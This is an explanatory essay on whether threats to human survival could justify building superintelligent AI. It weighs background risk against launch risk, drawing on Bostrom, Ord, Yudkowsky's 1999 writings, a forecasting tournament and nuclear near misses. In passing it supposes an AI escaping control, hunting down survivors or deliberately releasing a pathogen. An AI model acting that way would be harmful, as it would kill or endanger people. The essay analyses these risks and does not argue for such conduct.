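# Whether humanity is ready for superintelligent AI, and whether threats to its survival could justify building it

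## The argument from survival and the terms needed to judge it

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms humans at practically every cognitive task, from scientific research to strategy and persuasion. Nobody has built it yet, and people disagree sharply over whether anyone should. One argument for building it is that humanity may well destroy itself through war, engineered disease or some later technology, and superintelligence could prevent this. Critics reply that if existing institutions cannot manage those dangers, humanity is not ready to build something more dangerous.

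Both sides largely agree that human technology has grown faster than the human ability to handle it. One side concludes that humanity needs help from superintelligent AI, and the other that humanity should not attempt building it, the hardest case, while still failing at easier ones. Choosing between them requires several judgements that are easy to confuse, some about probabilities, some about values and one about authority.

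### Risk by the year and risk all at once

Suppose a car breaks down at night in a live lane of a motorway. The driver can stay in the seat, where every minute brings a small chance that a lorry hits the car, or run across the lanes to the verge. Running is also dangerous, but the driver faces that danger only once and is safe after getting across. How long to wait depends on how the two dangers compare and on how the traffic is changing. If it is thinning, running in ten minutes will be safer than running now.

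An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, explains the distinction between state risks and step risks, which it credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state risk comes with being in a certain state, so it grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new state. The philosopher Toby Ord preferred the name "transition risk" in *The Precipice* (2020). *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) applied the distinction to the question of when launching advanced AI would be a rational gamble.

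For superintelligence, the minutes in the car correspond to *background risk* (λ), the yearly probability of existential catastrophe from all causes other than superintelligence. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) uses a close variant, a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently sets global welfare to about zero. Disasters that humanity can recover from don't count toward λ, so it can be low even in a century with many of them. For example, a nuclear war that killed two billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild, while a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count even if it killed few people.

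Small yearly probabilities add up, however. At a λ of 0.1%, a figure chosen only because the arithmetic is easy, the chance of catastrophe is 4.9% over fifty years, 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. (A single yearly figure is a simplification. A new weapon technology can bring a one-off danger of its own when it arrives.)

The run across the lanes corresponds to *transition risk*, p, the one-off probability that launching superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe. Its value for a launch today is p0. Thinning traffic corresponds to the *rate of safety progress*, k, the continuous yearly rate at which waiting lowers transition risk. After t years of waiting,

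p = p0 · e^(−kt)

If transition risk falls by 10% a year, k is about 0.105, since e^(−0.105) is about 0.9. At that rate, a starting risk p0 of 10% would fall to about 3.5% after ten years. But k may not be positive. If the only effect of a delay were that less careful developers launched instead, waiting would raise p.

A *pause* is a deliberate delay in developing or deploying more capable AI, whether by one developer, by a state or under an international agreement. *Readiness* means the technical and institutional conditions that must hold before building superintelligence is acceptable. The two sides define those conditions differently.

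Two more terms concern whose losses count. The *impersonal view* counts everyone who might ever live. Bostrom summed it up in *Superintelligence* (2014) as "the more happy lives created, the better", provided the lives are worth living. Since far more people could live in the future than are alive now, humanity's survival outweighs other considerations on this view. The *person-affecting view* counts only the interests of people who already exist. They will die of old age if nothing else kills them first, so on this view a delay does harm unrelated to extinction.

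The last term, the *time of perils*, refers to the hypothesis that existential risk is high now, because of dangers such as nuclear weapons and biotechnology, but will become permanently low if humanity survives the present period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner trace the idea to Derek Parfit, Carl Sagan and Ord. The case for building superintelligence is strongest if nothing else could end this period, and weaker if better institutions would end it anyway.

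### The five premises

The *survival argument* holds that superintelligence should exist because it would protect humanity from other existential threats. The full argument has five premises.

1. Background risk is substantial. Judging this takes an estimate of how likely humanity is to destroy itself if nobody ever builds superintelligence.
2. Background risk will not fall enough by other means. The relevant evidence is how well treaties, regulators and laboratories have contained dangerous technologies so far.
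3. Superintelligence would lower it. One has to check this threat by threat, for war as well as for disease, and subtract any new dangers that superintelligence would bring.
4. Transition risk is smaller than the risk removed. How much risk survival could justify depends on the time horizon, and on whether future people count or only those now alive.
5. Waiting would not improve the bargain. Here the question is whether a pause would make humanity readier faster than background risk piles up.

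If all five premises hold, launching superintelligence now is a better bet for humanity than launching it later or never. Whether any particular company or government may take that risk on everyone's behalf is a separate question. A person could accept every premise and still think that nobody has the right to go ahead.

People who make the argument briefly tend to leave out the premise about waiting, though the made-up figures above show how much the conclusion depends on it. Suppose superintelligence would reduce λ from 0.1% a year to zero, at a transition risk of 10%. Over a century, launching adds slightly more risk than it removes, 10% against 9.5%. Over a thousand years, it removes far more than it adds, if λ would otherwise have stayed the same. So somebody who cares about the long future should want superintelligence. But if safety research is lowering the transition risk p by a tenth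 each year, waiting one year removes one percentage point of that risk and adds only 0.1 points of background risk, so the same person should also want to wait. If λ were 2% and safety research progressed at the same rate, they should launch at once, because waiting a year would add more risk than it removed.

The premises are also harder to accept together than separately. An obvious reason to think background risk is high is that humans handle dangerous technology badly. But humans would also build superintelligence, so the same evidence suggests that transition risk is high. A defender of the argument can answer that a safe launch might depend on one competent project, while avoiding war and engineered plagues depends on nearly everyone, every year. That could be right, but it is a further claim about how superintelligence would arrive, and it needs its own evidence.

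Superintelligence also might not lower background risk. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence confers and the greater ease of making dangerous technologies, whether or not a "rogue" system escapes control. If he is right, a launch could go as its builders intended and still raise λ.

### Two arguments that are easily confused with it

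One argument for building superintelligence is that a rival will build it anyway, so the more responsible party should build it first. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which introduces a strategy paper co-written by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, describes governments that see AI as a means to military dominance and a race that voluntary industry pauses cannot stop. This argument does not depend on background risk, because the rival would remain even if engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons disappeared. If every state joined a ban that inspectors could verify, the worry about rivals would end, but the survival argument would be unaffected. A race also does not by itself show that anyone should build superintelligence, since one can respond to a dangerous competitor with deterrence, as the title suggests.

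The other argument is that the benefits would be very large. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes medical advances that drastically extend healthy life, material abundance for everyone, and new tools for coordination and competent government. It also lists dangers from the same burst of progress, including bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology. Longer and richer lives would be worth having even in a world with no background risk. The survival argument compares one chance of existential catastrophe with another. The argument from benefits depends more on value judgments, because it requires deciding how much risk of catastrophe people should accept in exchange for something else.

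In practice writers combine them, which is fine if each argument is sound on its own. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists protection against war and bioweapons alongside saving people who would otherwise die soon. A reader persuaded by the combination should still ask which argument they find persuasive, because evidence that λ is low would weaken one but not the other.

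### Nanotechnology and the first version of the argument

In the late 1990s the technology that worried futurists most was molecular nanotechnology, machines that would build things atom by atom and might copy themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now among the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, was then trying to bring it about as fast as he could. In March 1999 he wrote to the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists, that without some kind of transhuman intelligence soon "we're dead meat". He gave humanity at most a 30% chance. His most realistic dates were 2020 for an AI that improves itself to superhuman level and before 2015 for a war fought with nanotechnology, so by his own estimate the AI would come too late to prevent the war unless someone sped up its development. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, the reply that preserves these lines, den Otter (1999) wrote that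 not everyone need die and that the thing to build was a space vehicle.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) turned the worry into a programme. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and that to avoid losing, "we need to outrace" it. His target for a self-improving AI was 2010, and preferably 2005. He described these as deadlines for beating more destructive technologies, not as the most likely dates. In case nanotechnology came first, he wanted some fraction of humanity to survive in space stations away from the danger, and programmers to have an AI already designed, ready to run by brute force on the far more powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. He therefore saw superintelligence as the best protection, but not the only possible one.

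That October another participant, Xiaoguang Li, argued that somebody should create a designed superhuman mind before a nanotechnological war comes. Li considered such a war virtually certain because destruction is easier than construction and humanity has a "lackluster record" with earlier technologies. Superhuman minds that grew out of human ones after the war would, in Li's view, be no more likely to be benevolent than minds designed from scratch. Li added that AI is easier to build than enhanced human intelligence, so enhancing humans first would mean suppressing AI. Yudkowsky (1999) replied, "So far, so good," in *The next 100 months*.

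Li then asked whether creating such a mind would improve the odds, since humanity would most likely mean less to it than a virus particle means to a person. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know, but would put "the probability" between 10% and 60%. It is unclear whether he meant the probability that humanity survives or the probability that it does not matter to its creation. Transition risk was between 40% and 90% on the first reading and between 10% and 60% on the second. Either way, the person pressing hardest for speed had only a very rough estimate of the risk on which the bargain depended. He argued that waiting to find out was impossible, because profit, idealism and general technical progress were all pushing towards AI and nanotechnology, and "we can't slow down". This resembles the argument about rivals, and he used it here in place of the premise about waiting.

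Yudkowsky later thought he had been wrong. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he recalls hearing fellow enthusiasts say in 1997 or 1998 that defence against nanotechnology would be easy. He objected that offence had been beating defence since 1945, and noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. He kept his existing plan to run "full steam ahead on AI" and changed only his reason for it. A second essay from the same month, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), places the reversal in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw what they would really have done. He now held that nobody can see what the problem demands without learning to "turn your back on your rivals and the ticking clock".

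This history does not refute the survival argument. A conclusion may be correct even if someone reached it before finding the reasons for it, and Yudkowsky revised his view of transition risk and haste without deciding that nanotechnology was harmless. But 2015 passed without a nanotechnological war, which is a reason to be wary of confident estimates of λ that rest on weapons nobody has yet made.

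Bostrom's version of the argument concerned the order in which technologies are developed. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, he wrote that superintelligence was worth promoting because it would help against a broad range of other threats. For instance, it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous interval between the first self-replicating nanomachines and adequate defences against them. Nanotechnology, by contrast, would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. People would have to face those risks at some point anyway, so he thought it was better to have superintelligence early.

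*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical EA Forum post that reprints the passage, takes the reasoning to an absurd end. It multiplies 10^52 possible future lives by a 10^−40 chance of saving them, values each of the resulting trillion lives at $3,000, and concludes that donors should give $3 quadrillion. The satire works against arguments that use a huge stake to make up for a negligible probability. It is weaker against the survival argument set out above, because the same stake appears on both sides of that comparison and cancels, leaving only the question of whether p is smaller than the risk removed. The objection that both numbers are guesses still applies.

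Bostrom included the point about sequence in a chapter on technology strategy in *Superintelligence* (2014). The book recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and it discusses the order in which technologies should arrive. It argues that superintelligence would bring countermeasures to natural risks such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and pandemics, which "would be virtually eliminated". Preferring that superintelligence arrive before nanotechnology is not a case for hurrying, because people could also achieve that order by holding back nanotechnology, without shortening the time for safety work.

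*Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, reports that he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad on the impersonal view, partly because it would bring machine intelligence sooner. This view rested on his judgement that the state risks of the period before AI are low compared with the step risk of AI itself. If that judgement is right, the order of arrival still matters, but the fifth premise fails and it is better to wait.

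The same guide includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect around 10^22 stars but no sign of any other civilization, so some step on the way from a star to a spacefaring society must be almost impossible to pass. If that step is still ahead of humanity, it is probably not a runaway superintelligence, because such a machine would spread through space and be visible. The danger would then come from something that happens before AI. How much this should raise anyone's λ depends on where the hard step is, and it may well be in our past, for example at the origin of life.

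### How often people make the argument, and what they disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) offers a rough measure of how common the survival argument is among prominent speakers. It uses the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include many AI researchers and technology executives. The sample covers episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except two that were unavailable.

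Language models condensed each guest's remarks on the risks and effects of AI into a summary, then extracted "reasoning chains" from the summaries, each consisting of a conclusion and the premises that lead to it. They labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. At each stage, DeepSeek and Claude worked independently, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and decided the final result. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, 209 of them on existential risk (87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic, 16 neutral).

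The models then compared the optimistic chains on existential risk with the pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs by the same speaker. They classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as real contradictions and identified the points of conflict in nearly all of those. A conflict counted as a root if it did not depend on any other. In one pair, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. One root of their disagreement is whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and their conflict over whether step-by-step guardrails can work depends on it. Two other roots concern whether failures would be recoverable.

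Across all the pairs, about two-thirds of root disagreements on existential risk were over causal claims (40.1%) or forecasts (25.7%). Another 19.0% were over current facts and 11.1% over values. Value judgements made up a larger share, 16.6%, of the premises people used.

The survival argument appeared in six chains from five speakers. As the study records it, humanity faces threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, advanced AI could neutralize them or help humans solve problems now beyond them, and AI is therefore more likely to prevent self-destruction than to cause it. This is a simplified version of the five premises, without a step about waiting. Other optimistic chains were much more common. Fifty concern how quickly AI could gain decisive power, or whether people can engineer and control its motives, and most of these conclude that the danger is remote or manageable.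 The survival argument is unusual because someone can accept that the danger is real and still want to build the AI. The pessimistic chain closest to the worry about readiness appeared eleven times, from ten speakers. In that chain, technology outgrows human wisdom and oversight until civilization may destroy itself.

If the breakdown is right, evidence can help settle much of this dispute, since people can partly test forecasts and causal claims. Koçak and colleagues point out that an earlier project, in which experts with opposing views on AI risk argued for months, also traced their differences mainly to forecasts and causal models. Even so, the experts barely converged, so disagreements can persist even when they are testable in principle.

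The sample, however, comes from one podcast, with one host choosing the guests and asking the questions. Six chains cannot show how common the survival argument is among AI researchers or the public, and how common an argument is has no bearing on whether it is sound. Many of the paired speakers never talked to each other, and might have resolved some of their differences if they had. Two doctoral students checked the extraction on thirty summaries and accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation, but the models had written those summaries, and the students did not check the later sorting of disagreements into causes, forecasts and values. The figure for values is probably the least reliable, because speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, more than for any other kind of premise, and the models had to infer them. Two guests who both call extinction unacceptable may disagree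 about whether unborn generations count, and that disagreement can easily go unrecorded if neither mentions it.

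## How likely humanity is to destroy itself without superintelligence

Because humans have never gone extinct, estimates of the background risk λ are based on how long humanity has lasted, what informed people think of particular threats, and how often humanity has come close to disaster. Humanity's long survival is by far the strongest evidence, but it applies only to natural dangers, which are probably a small part of the total risk.

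### Natural risk

If natural causes threaten humanity with extinction at a constant yearly rate μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this formula to find which rates would make humanity's survival so far unlikely. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long is about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance is one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the same one-in-ten threshold gives a bound of 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century.

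These figures are upper bounds, and the true risk could be far lower. They also cover natural hazards that nobody has thought of, since humanity's ancestors lived with those too. Adding up separate estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes and other known hazards would leave out the unknown ones.

One objection is that only a species that has lasted long enough to do science can date its own fossils, so a long record may be guaranteed whatever the risk was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by assuming that early humans had to pass a further step, such as language or writing, before they could study their past. If that step comes by chance at a constant rate, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two, however slow the rate. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few lineages that reached science would have reached it early. For example, if extinction typically came within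 1,000 years and the step took a million years on average, the survivors would typically look back on a past of about 1,000 years, whereas humans look back on at least 200,000. The bias becomes severe only if the step needs a long and nearly fixed time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that implausible, because biological and cultural change nearly always involves chance.

A different worry is that modern civilization is fragile in ways that earlier societies were not. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the field, reports this caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum. Cities depend on supply chains, and a new disease can travel by plane. But even if this made natural extinction ten times as likely as the lowest upper bound, the risk would be about 0.1% a century.

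The same method is almost useless for new technologies. The first nuclear explosion was in 1945, so the record for nuclear weapons is 81 years long. By the one-in-ten standard, surviving that long rules out only annual risks above 2.8%, and a 2.8% annual risk adds up to a 94% chance that humanity is destroyed within a century. The record is shorter for engineered pathogens, and there is none for weapons that nobody has invented.

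### Estimates of human-made risk

People have to rely on judgement to estimate these dangers. The best-known estimate, from Ord's *The Precipice*, puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century at about one in six. Ord meant his numbers to show the right order of magnitude, but *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* warns that readers may anchor on them anyway.

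Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten, which is more than half of that one in six. Anyone who cites the whole figure as a reason to build superintelligence is therefore counting the danger of AI as a reason to build AI. The AI risk belongs to transition risk and has to be removed before anyone uses the figure for λ.

A one in six chance of catastrophe this century leaves a 0.833 chance of avoiding one. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe from AI is 0.9. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding one from any other cause is 0.833 ÷ 0.9, or 0.926, so the risk from other causes is 7.4% a century. For a constant yearly rate λ, e^(−100λ) = 0.926, so λ = −ln(0.926) ÷ 100 = 0.00077, which is 0.077% a year, or about 1 in 1,300. Dividing 7.4% by 100 gives nearly the same result, but this shortcut becomes less accurate as the risk grows. For a 50% risk over a century, it gives 0.5% a year,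 when the correct rate is 0.69%.

Engineered pandemics account for nearly half of the non-AI risk, at one in thirty. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that the philosopher David Thorstad has criticized this figure and the one for climate change as too high. They also cite a 2008 survey in which risk experts estimated a 19% chance of extinction by 2100. Most of that risk also came from technologies still to be developed.

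The largest systematic attempt to gather such judgements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about near-term events. They made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them, with prizes for persuasive reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the overall results, and a later post on the EA Forum breaks them down by cause and compares them with Ord's estimates. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Ord's category also includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential. "Specialists" are experts in the field concerned.

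| Cause | Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Specialists, extinction by 2100 | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 6% | 16.7% |

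The first two columns show that superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe 54 times as likely as nuclear extinction, and for engineered pathogens the ratio was 80. Using the catastrophe figures for λ would therefore greatly overstate it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, and that even the worst pandemic might miss some isolated groups. Participants may have rated AI highest for extinction because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

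AI's share of the risk is harder to remove from the tournament's estimates than from Ord's. The superforecasters' figures for the separate non-AI causes, including 0.0043% for natural hazards such as asteroids, add up to about 0.09%, but removing AI from their total of 1% leaves about 0.6%. They may have been considering threats that the tournament did not ask about, though medians of separate questions need not add up anyway. As yearly rates, the two results are about 0.001% and 0.008%. The same calculations for the specialists give yearly rates of 0.02% and 0.04%. Ord's estimate of λ, at nearly 0.08%, is the highest and is more than sixty times the lowest, though part of that gap comes from his wider definition.

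It is unclear whether superforecasters or specialists are the better guide to these risks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the first 38 questions with known answers, and that accuracy had no correlation with a person's views on long-run risk. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. This is a reason to doubt the superforecasters on AI, but it is weak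 evidence about their judgement of nuclear war.

Even if humanity survives to 2100, that may not show whose estimate of the risk was better. Suppose one person puts the chance that humanity destroys itself by then at 3% and another puts it at 0.38%. The first gives survival a 97% chance and the second 99.6%, so survival would hardly favour either estimate.

Many of the participants may also have had no firm number in mind. In a survey of the public alongside the tournament, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect on tournament participants was probably smaller, but nobody had measured it. The experts were also not a random sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has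 long taken existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

The figure for engineered pathogens is particularly unreliable. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that only seven specialists answered the final survey on it. The median specialist expected no bioweapon attack by 2050 that would kill even 100,000 people, yet put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 1%. These answers are hard to reconcile unless the danger comes late in the century or from something other than a bioweapon attack. Williams suggests that respondents may not have connected their answers, or that some were imagining an AI that releases a pathogen on purpose. If some were imagining this, the non-AI estimate still includes some AI risk.

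AI well short of superintelligence can also add to background risk. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI lets an additional tenth of science and engineering graduates make pathogens as complex as influenza and helps them plan attacks. Safeguards could make the increase much smaller. Most epidemics would come nowhere near ending humanity, so the effect on λ is far smaller than the effect on expected deaths. Still, forecasts from 2022 will be too low on this point if the forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it has.

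A last difficulty is that all these forecasts take into account the chance that superintelligence arrives, while background risk is the risk if it never does. Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive by 2050 and end engineered plagues would give a low figure for plagues by 2100, even if they believed λ was high.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, about four years after his book came out, Ord explains that the risk from climate change has fallen, partly because emissions are no longer heading for the worst scenarios. Scientists have also narrowed the likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes the extremes less likely. But he thinks nuclear risk has risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a collapse in funding for work on nuclear peace, and the prospect of a new arms race. In the book, he gave a low figure for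 nuclear risk partly because no known scientific pathway led from a war with current arsenals to extinction. Much larger arsenals would weaken that reason.

### What nuclear near misses can prove

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but some have come close. Leaders during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 put the chance of nuclear war at between 10% and 50%, according to *The Precipice*. In a description quoted in Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), hawks among the American advisers favoured whatever was most likely to force the missiles out of Cuba, even at a small risk of disaster, while doves favoured whatever made disaster least likely. Other close calls came from faulty equipment. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

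If we take the leaders' figures at face value and ignore every other incident, a single 10% chance of nuclear war spread over 81 years averages 0.13% a year, and a 50% chance averages 0.86%. Most nuclear wars would not be existential catastrophes, so only a fraction of these rates counts toward λ. If one in 54 were, as the superforecasters' figures suggest for very large wars, the missile crisis alone would contribute 0.002% to 0.016% a year to λ. That is more than the superforecasters' own nuclear forecast, which works out to about 0.001% a year, but well below Ord's total for all non-AI causes.

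The leaders' figures are uncertain, and the fact that war was avoided helps only a little in checking them. Suppose there have been ten crises of similar gravity. If each had a 10% chance of ending in war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was 35%, so peace is little evidence that 10% was too high. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of avoiding war was only 0.1%, so 50% is very hard to believe as an average. It is also hard to tell from the outside whether luck or safeguards prevented war. Petrov's judgement could be evidence that peace depended on one man's good sense, or that the Soviet system was right to have a person in his role.

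The fact that humanity has not gone extinct is weak evidence of safety, because only survivors can examine the record. If the Cuban missile crisis had killed everyone, nobody would be around to count it. The absence of nuclear war is better evidence, because most nuclear wars would leave billions of people able to report them. In general, the absence of an event is weaker evidence of safety when the event would leave fewer survivors. Near misses are useful evidence because they leave everyone alive to study them, and a world with a high underlying risk should have had many.

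Recent forecasts agree fairly well with the low end of these figures. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked experts and superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, according to the announcement on PR Newswire, *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*. Over 21 years, these correspond to about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. Ten million people dying so quickly would be an unprecedented horror, but they would be about one in eight hundred of the world's population.

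Nuclear war could lead to something far worse mainly through nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail for years. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one modelling team that estimates over five billion deaths from a war between Russia and the United States, and another that predicts less soot and milder effects. Even in the worse case, around three billion people would survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but would leave humanity much less able to deal with other threats. How much this indirect effect adds to λ is one of the larger gaps in the evidence.

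### Whether science will find cheap ways to cause mass destruction

Nuclear weapons have stayed in few hands because they need scarce material and a large industry. Physics happens to impose those requirements, and the next weapon might be easier to make. Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, from 2019, holds that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity becomes far better at preventing misuse and cooperating globally. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn many beneficial or mixed balls, but so far no black one, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

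Nielsen frames the question around a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill nearly everyone. None exists as far as anyone knows, but he suggests candidates. One is mirror bacteria, whose molecules would all be mirror images of the ordinary ones. Immune systems might fail to recognize them, so several scientists who had been working towards creating them have publicly abandoned the work. Another is a simple nuclear weapon. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, believed there was a method of making one that was so simple he did not want to describe it, though a builder would still need fissile material. Researchers have also accidentally made mousepox fully lethal to vaccinated mice.

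Most people have no wish to end the world, but some do. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had over 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and its leaders tried to bring about an apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. They killed dozens of people. The risk of extinction grows with the number of people capable of causing it. Suppose, for illustration, that each year one in a hundred million capable people would try to kill everyone and succeed. If the number of capable people grew from ten thousand to a million, the yearly risk would rise from 0.01% to 1%, even if people became no more malicious.

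In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) argues that whether science will discover a recipe for ruin depends on what defences exist and the order in which inventions arrive, as well as on nature. A pathogen that would devastate one population may not harm another that is immune. But some recipes might be "dominant", so hard to defend against that the only protection is never to develop the science behind them. Nielsen thinks people will probably find recipes for ruin one day under existing institutions, though he admits this rests on intuition. He suspects that physicists and chemists share this intuition more often than economists do because they have a better sense of what may be hidden in matter. There is no way to test that, and people who find such recipes implausible are also relying on intuition.

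Nielsen writes that if superintelligence were not on the horizon, he would probably leave worries about humanity's survival to future generations, because humanity has so far handled the problems that technology creates surprisingly well. He considers the matter urgent because superintelligence could find in years what might otherwise take centuries. His reasons therefore support a high risk in a world with superintelligence but only a modest λ, for now, in a world without it, which is a difficulty for the survival argument.

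### Whether the risk would fall by itself

The long-run risk depends heavily on how long a yearly rate lasts. At Ord's 0.077% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 54% over a thousand years. If the rate held for two hundred years and then dropped to nearly zero, a scenario called the time of perils, the total would stay at about 14% however long humanity went on. Ord expects the dangerous period to last no more than a few centuries, because humanity will either learn self-control or succumb.

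The tournament participants disagreed about how the risk of extinction will change over time, but their forecasts lean towards a decline. Williams reports that the median superforecaster expected humanity to go extinct around the year 15,000, and the median expert around 6261. If the yearly risk implied by their forecasts for 2100 stayed constant, the median dates would be about 7400 and 2900. Both groups therefore seem to expect later centuries to be safer than this one, but still to carry some risk. This is only weak evidence, because the forecasts include AI risk and vary widely (superforecasters' dates ranged from 2250 to beyond the year 1,600,000).

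Economic growth could eventually make humanity less likely to destroy itself. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins summarize Aschenbrenner and Trammell as arguing that a richer world can better afford safety. In Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model, the yearly risk of catastrophe rises with the level of technology and falls as people give up more consumption for protection. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they sacrifice more for safety. Under fairly broad conditions, the risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Aschenbrenner and Trammell compare this pattern to the Kuznets curve, which economists use for problems that worsen and then improve as countries develop.

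Faster growth can make humanity safer overall, even if it raises the risk for a while. If a dangerous stage of technology carries a small, constant yearly risk, getting through it in fifty years instead of a hundred roughly halves the total risk from that stage. But this holds only for state risks, which build up with time. Hurrying doesn't avoid step risks, which come from a transition itself, such as the launch of superintelligence.

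The model also relies on good policy, since someone has to pay for the safety that people can afford. Covid gives mixed evidence on whether this happens. As Ord recounts, several vaccines were ready within a year, whereas the fastest previous vaccine had taken ten, and only a rich and technically advanced world could have managed it. But Britain spent disappointingly little on defences against future pandemics, and the United States did worse, though both could easily have paid for more. Protection against extinction benefits everyone, including those who pay nothing, so each government has a reason to leave it to others, even as economies grow.

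Thorstad doubts that any of the usual reasons for expecting a time of perils are good enough. He objected that an earlier version of the growth model tied risk to consumption, which suits climate change, whereas the dangers that worry people most come from technology itself. Settling other planets would protect against some disasters, but probably too slowly to end the dangerous period soon. The hope that humanity will grow wiser has little support so far. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later version of the model ties risk to technology, which answers part of the first objection, but the doubt about whether societies will spend enough on safety remains.

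He also showed that without a time of perils, temporary protection is no more valuable when risk is high than when it is low. If the annual risk λ stays constant, humanity can expect to last another 1/λ years, which is 1,300 years at Ord's rate. Removing all risk for one year saves humanity with probability λ, and humanity then lasts an expected 1/λ years more. The expected gain is therefore exactly one year, whether λ is 0.001% or 1%. On this reckoning, the survival argument depends on a permanent fall in risk. It requires λ to stay high for a very long time without superintelligence, and to drop almost to nothing and stay there with it.

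## Whether superintelligence would remove the other threats

The survival argument works only if superintelligence permanently lowers existential risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats this as true almost by definition. According to the paper, an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably does what people want, would not itself be a danger and would be powerful enough to eliminate every other existential risk. Bostrom is more careful in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writing that sufficiently advanced AI could "remove or reduce" many of these other risks.

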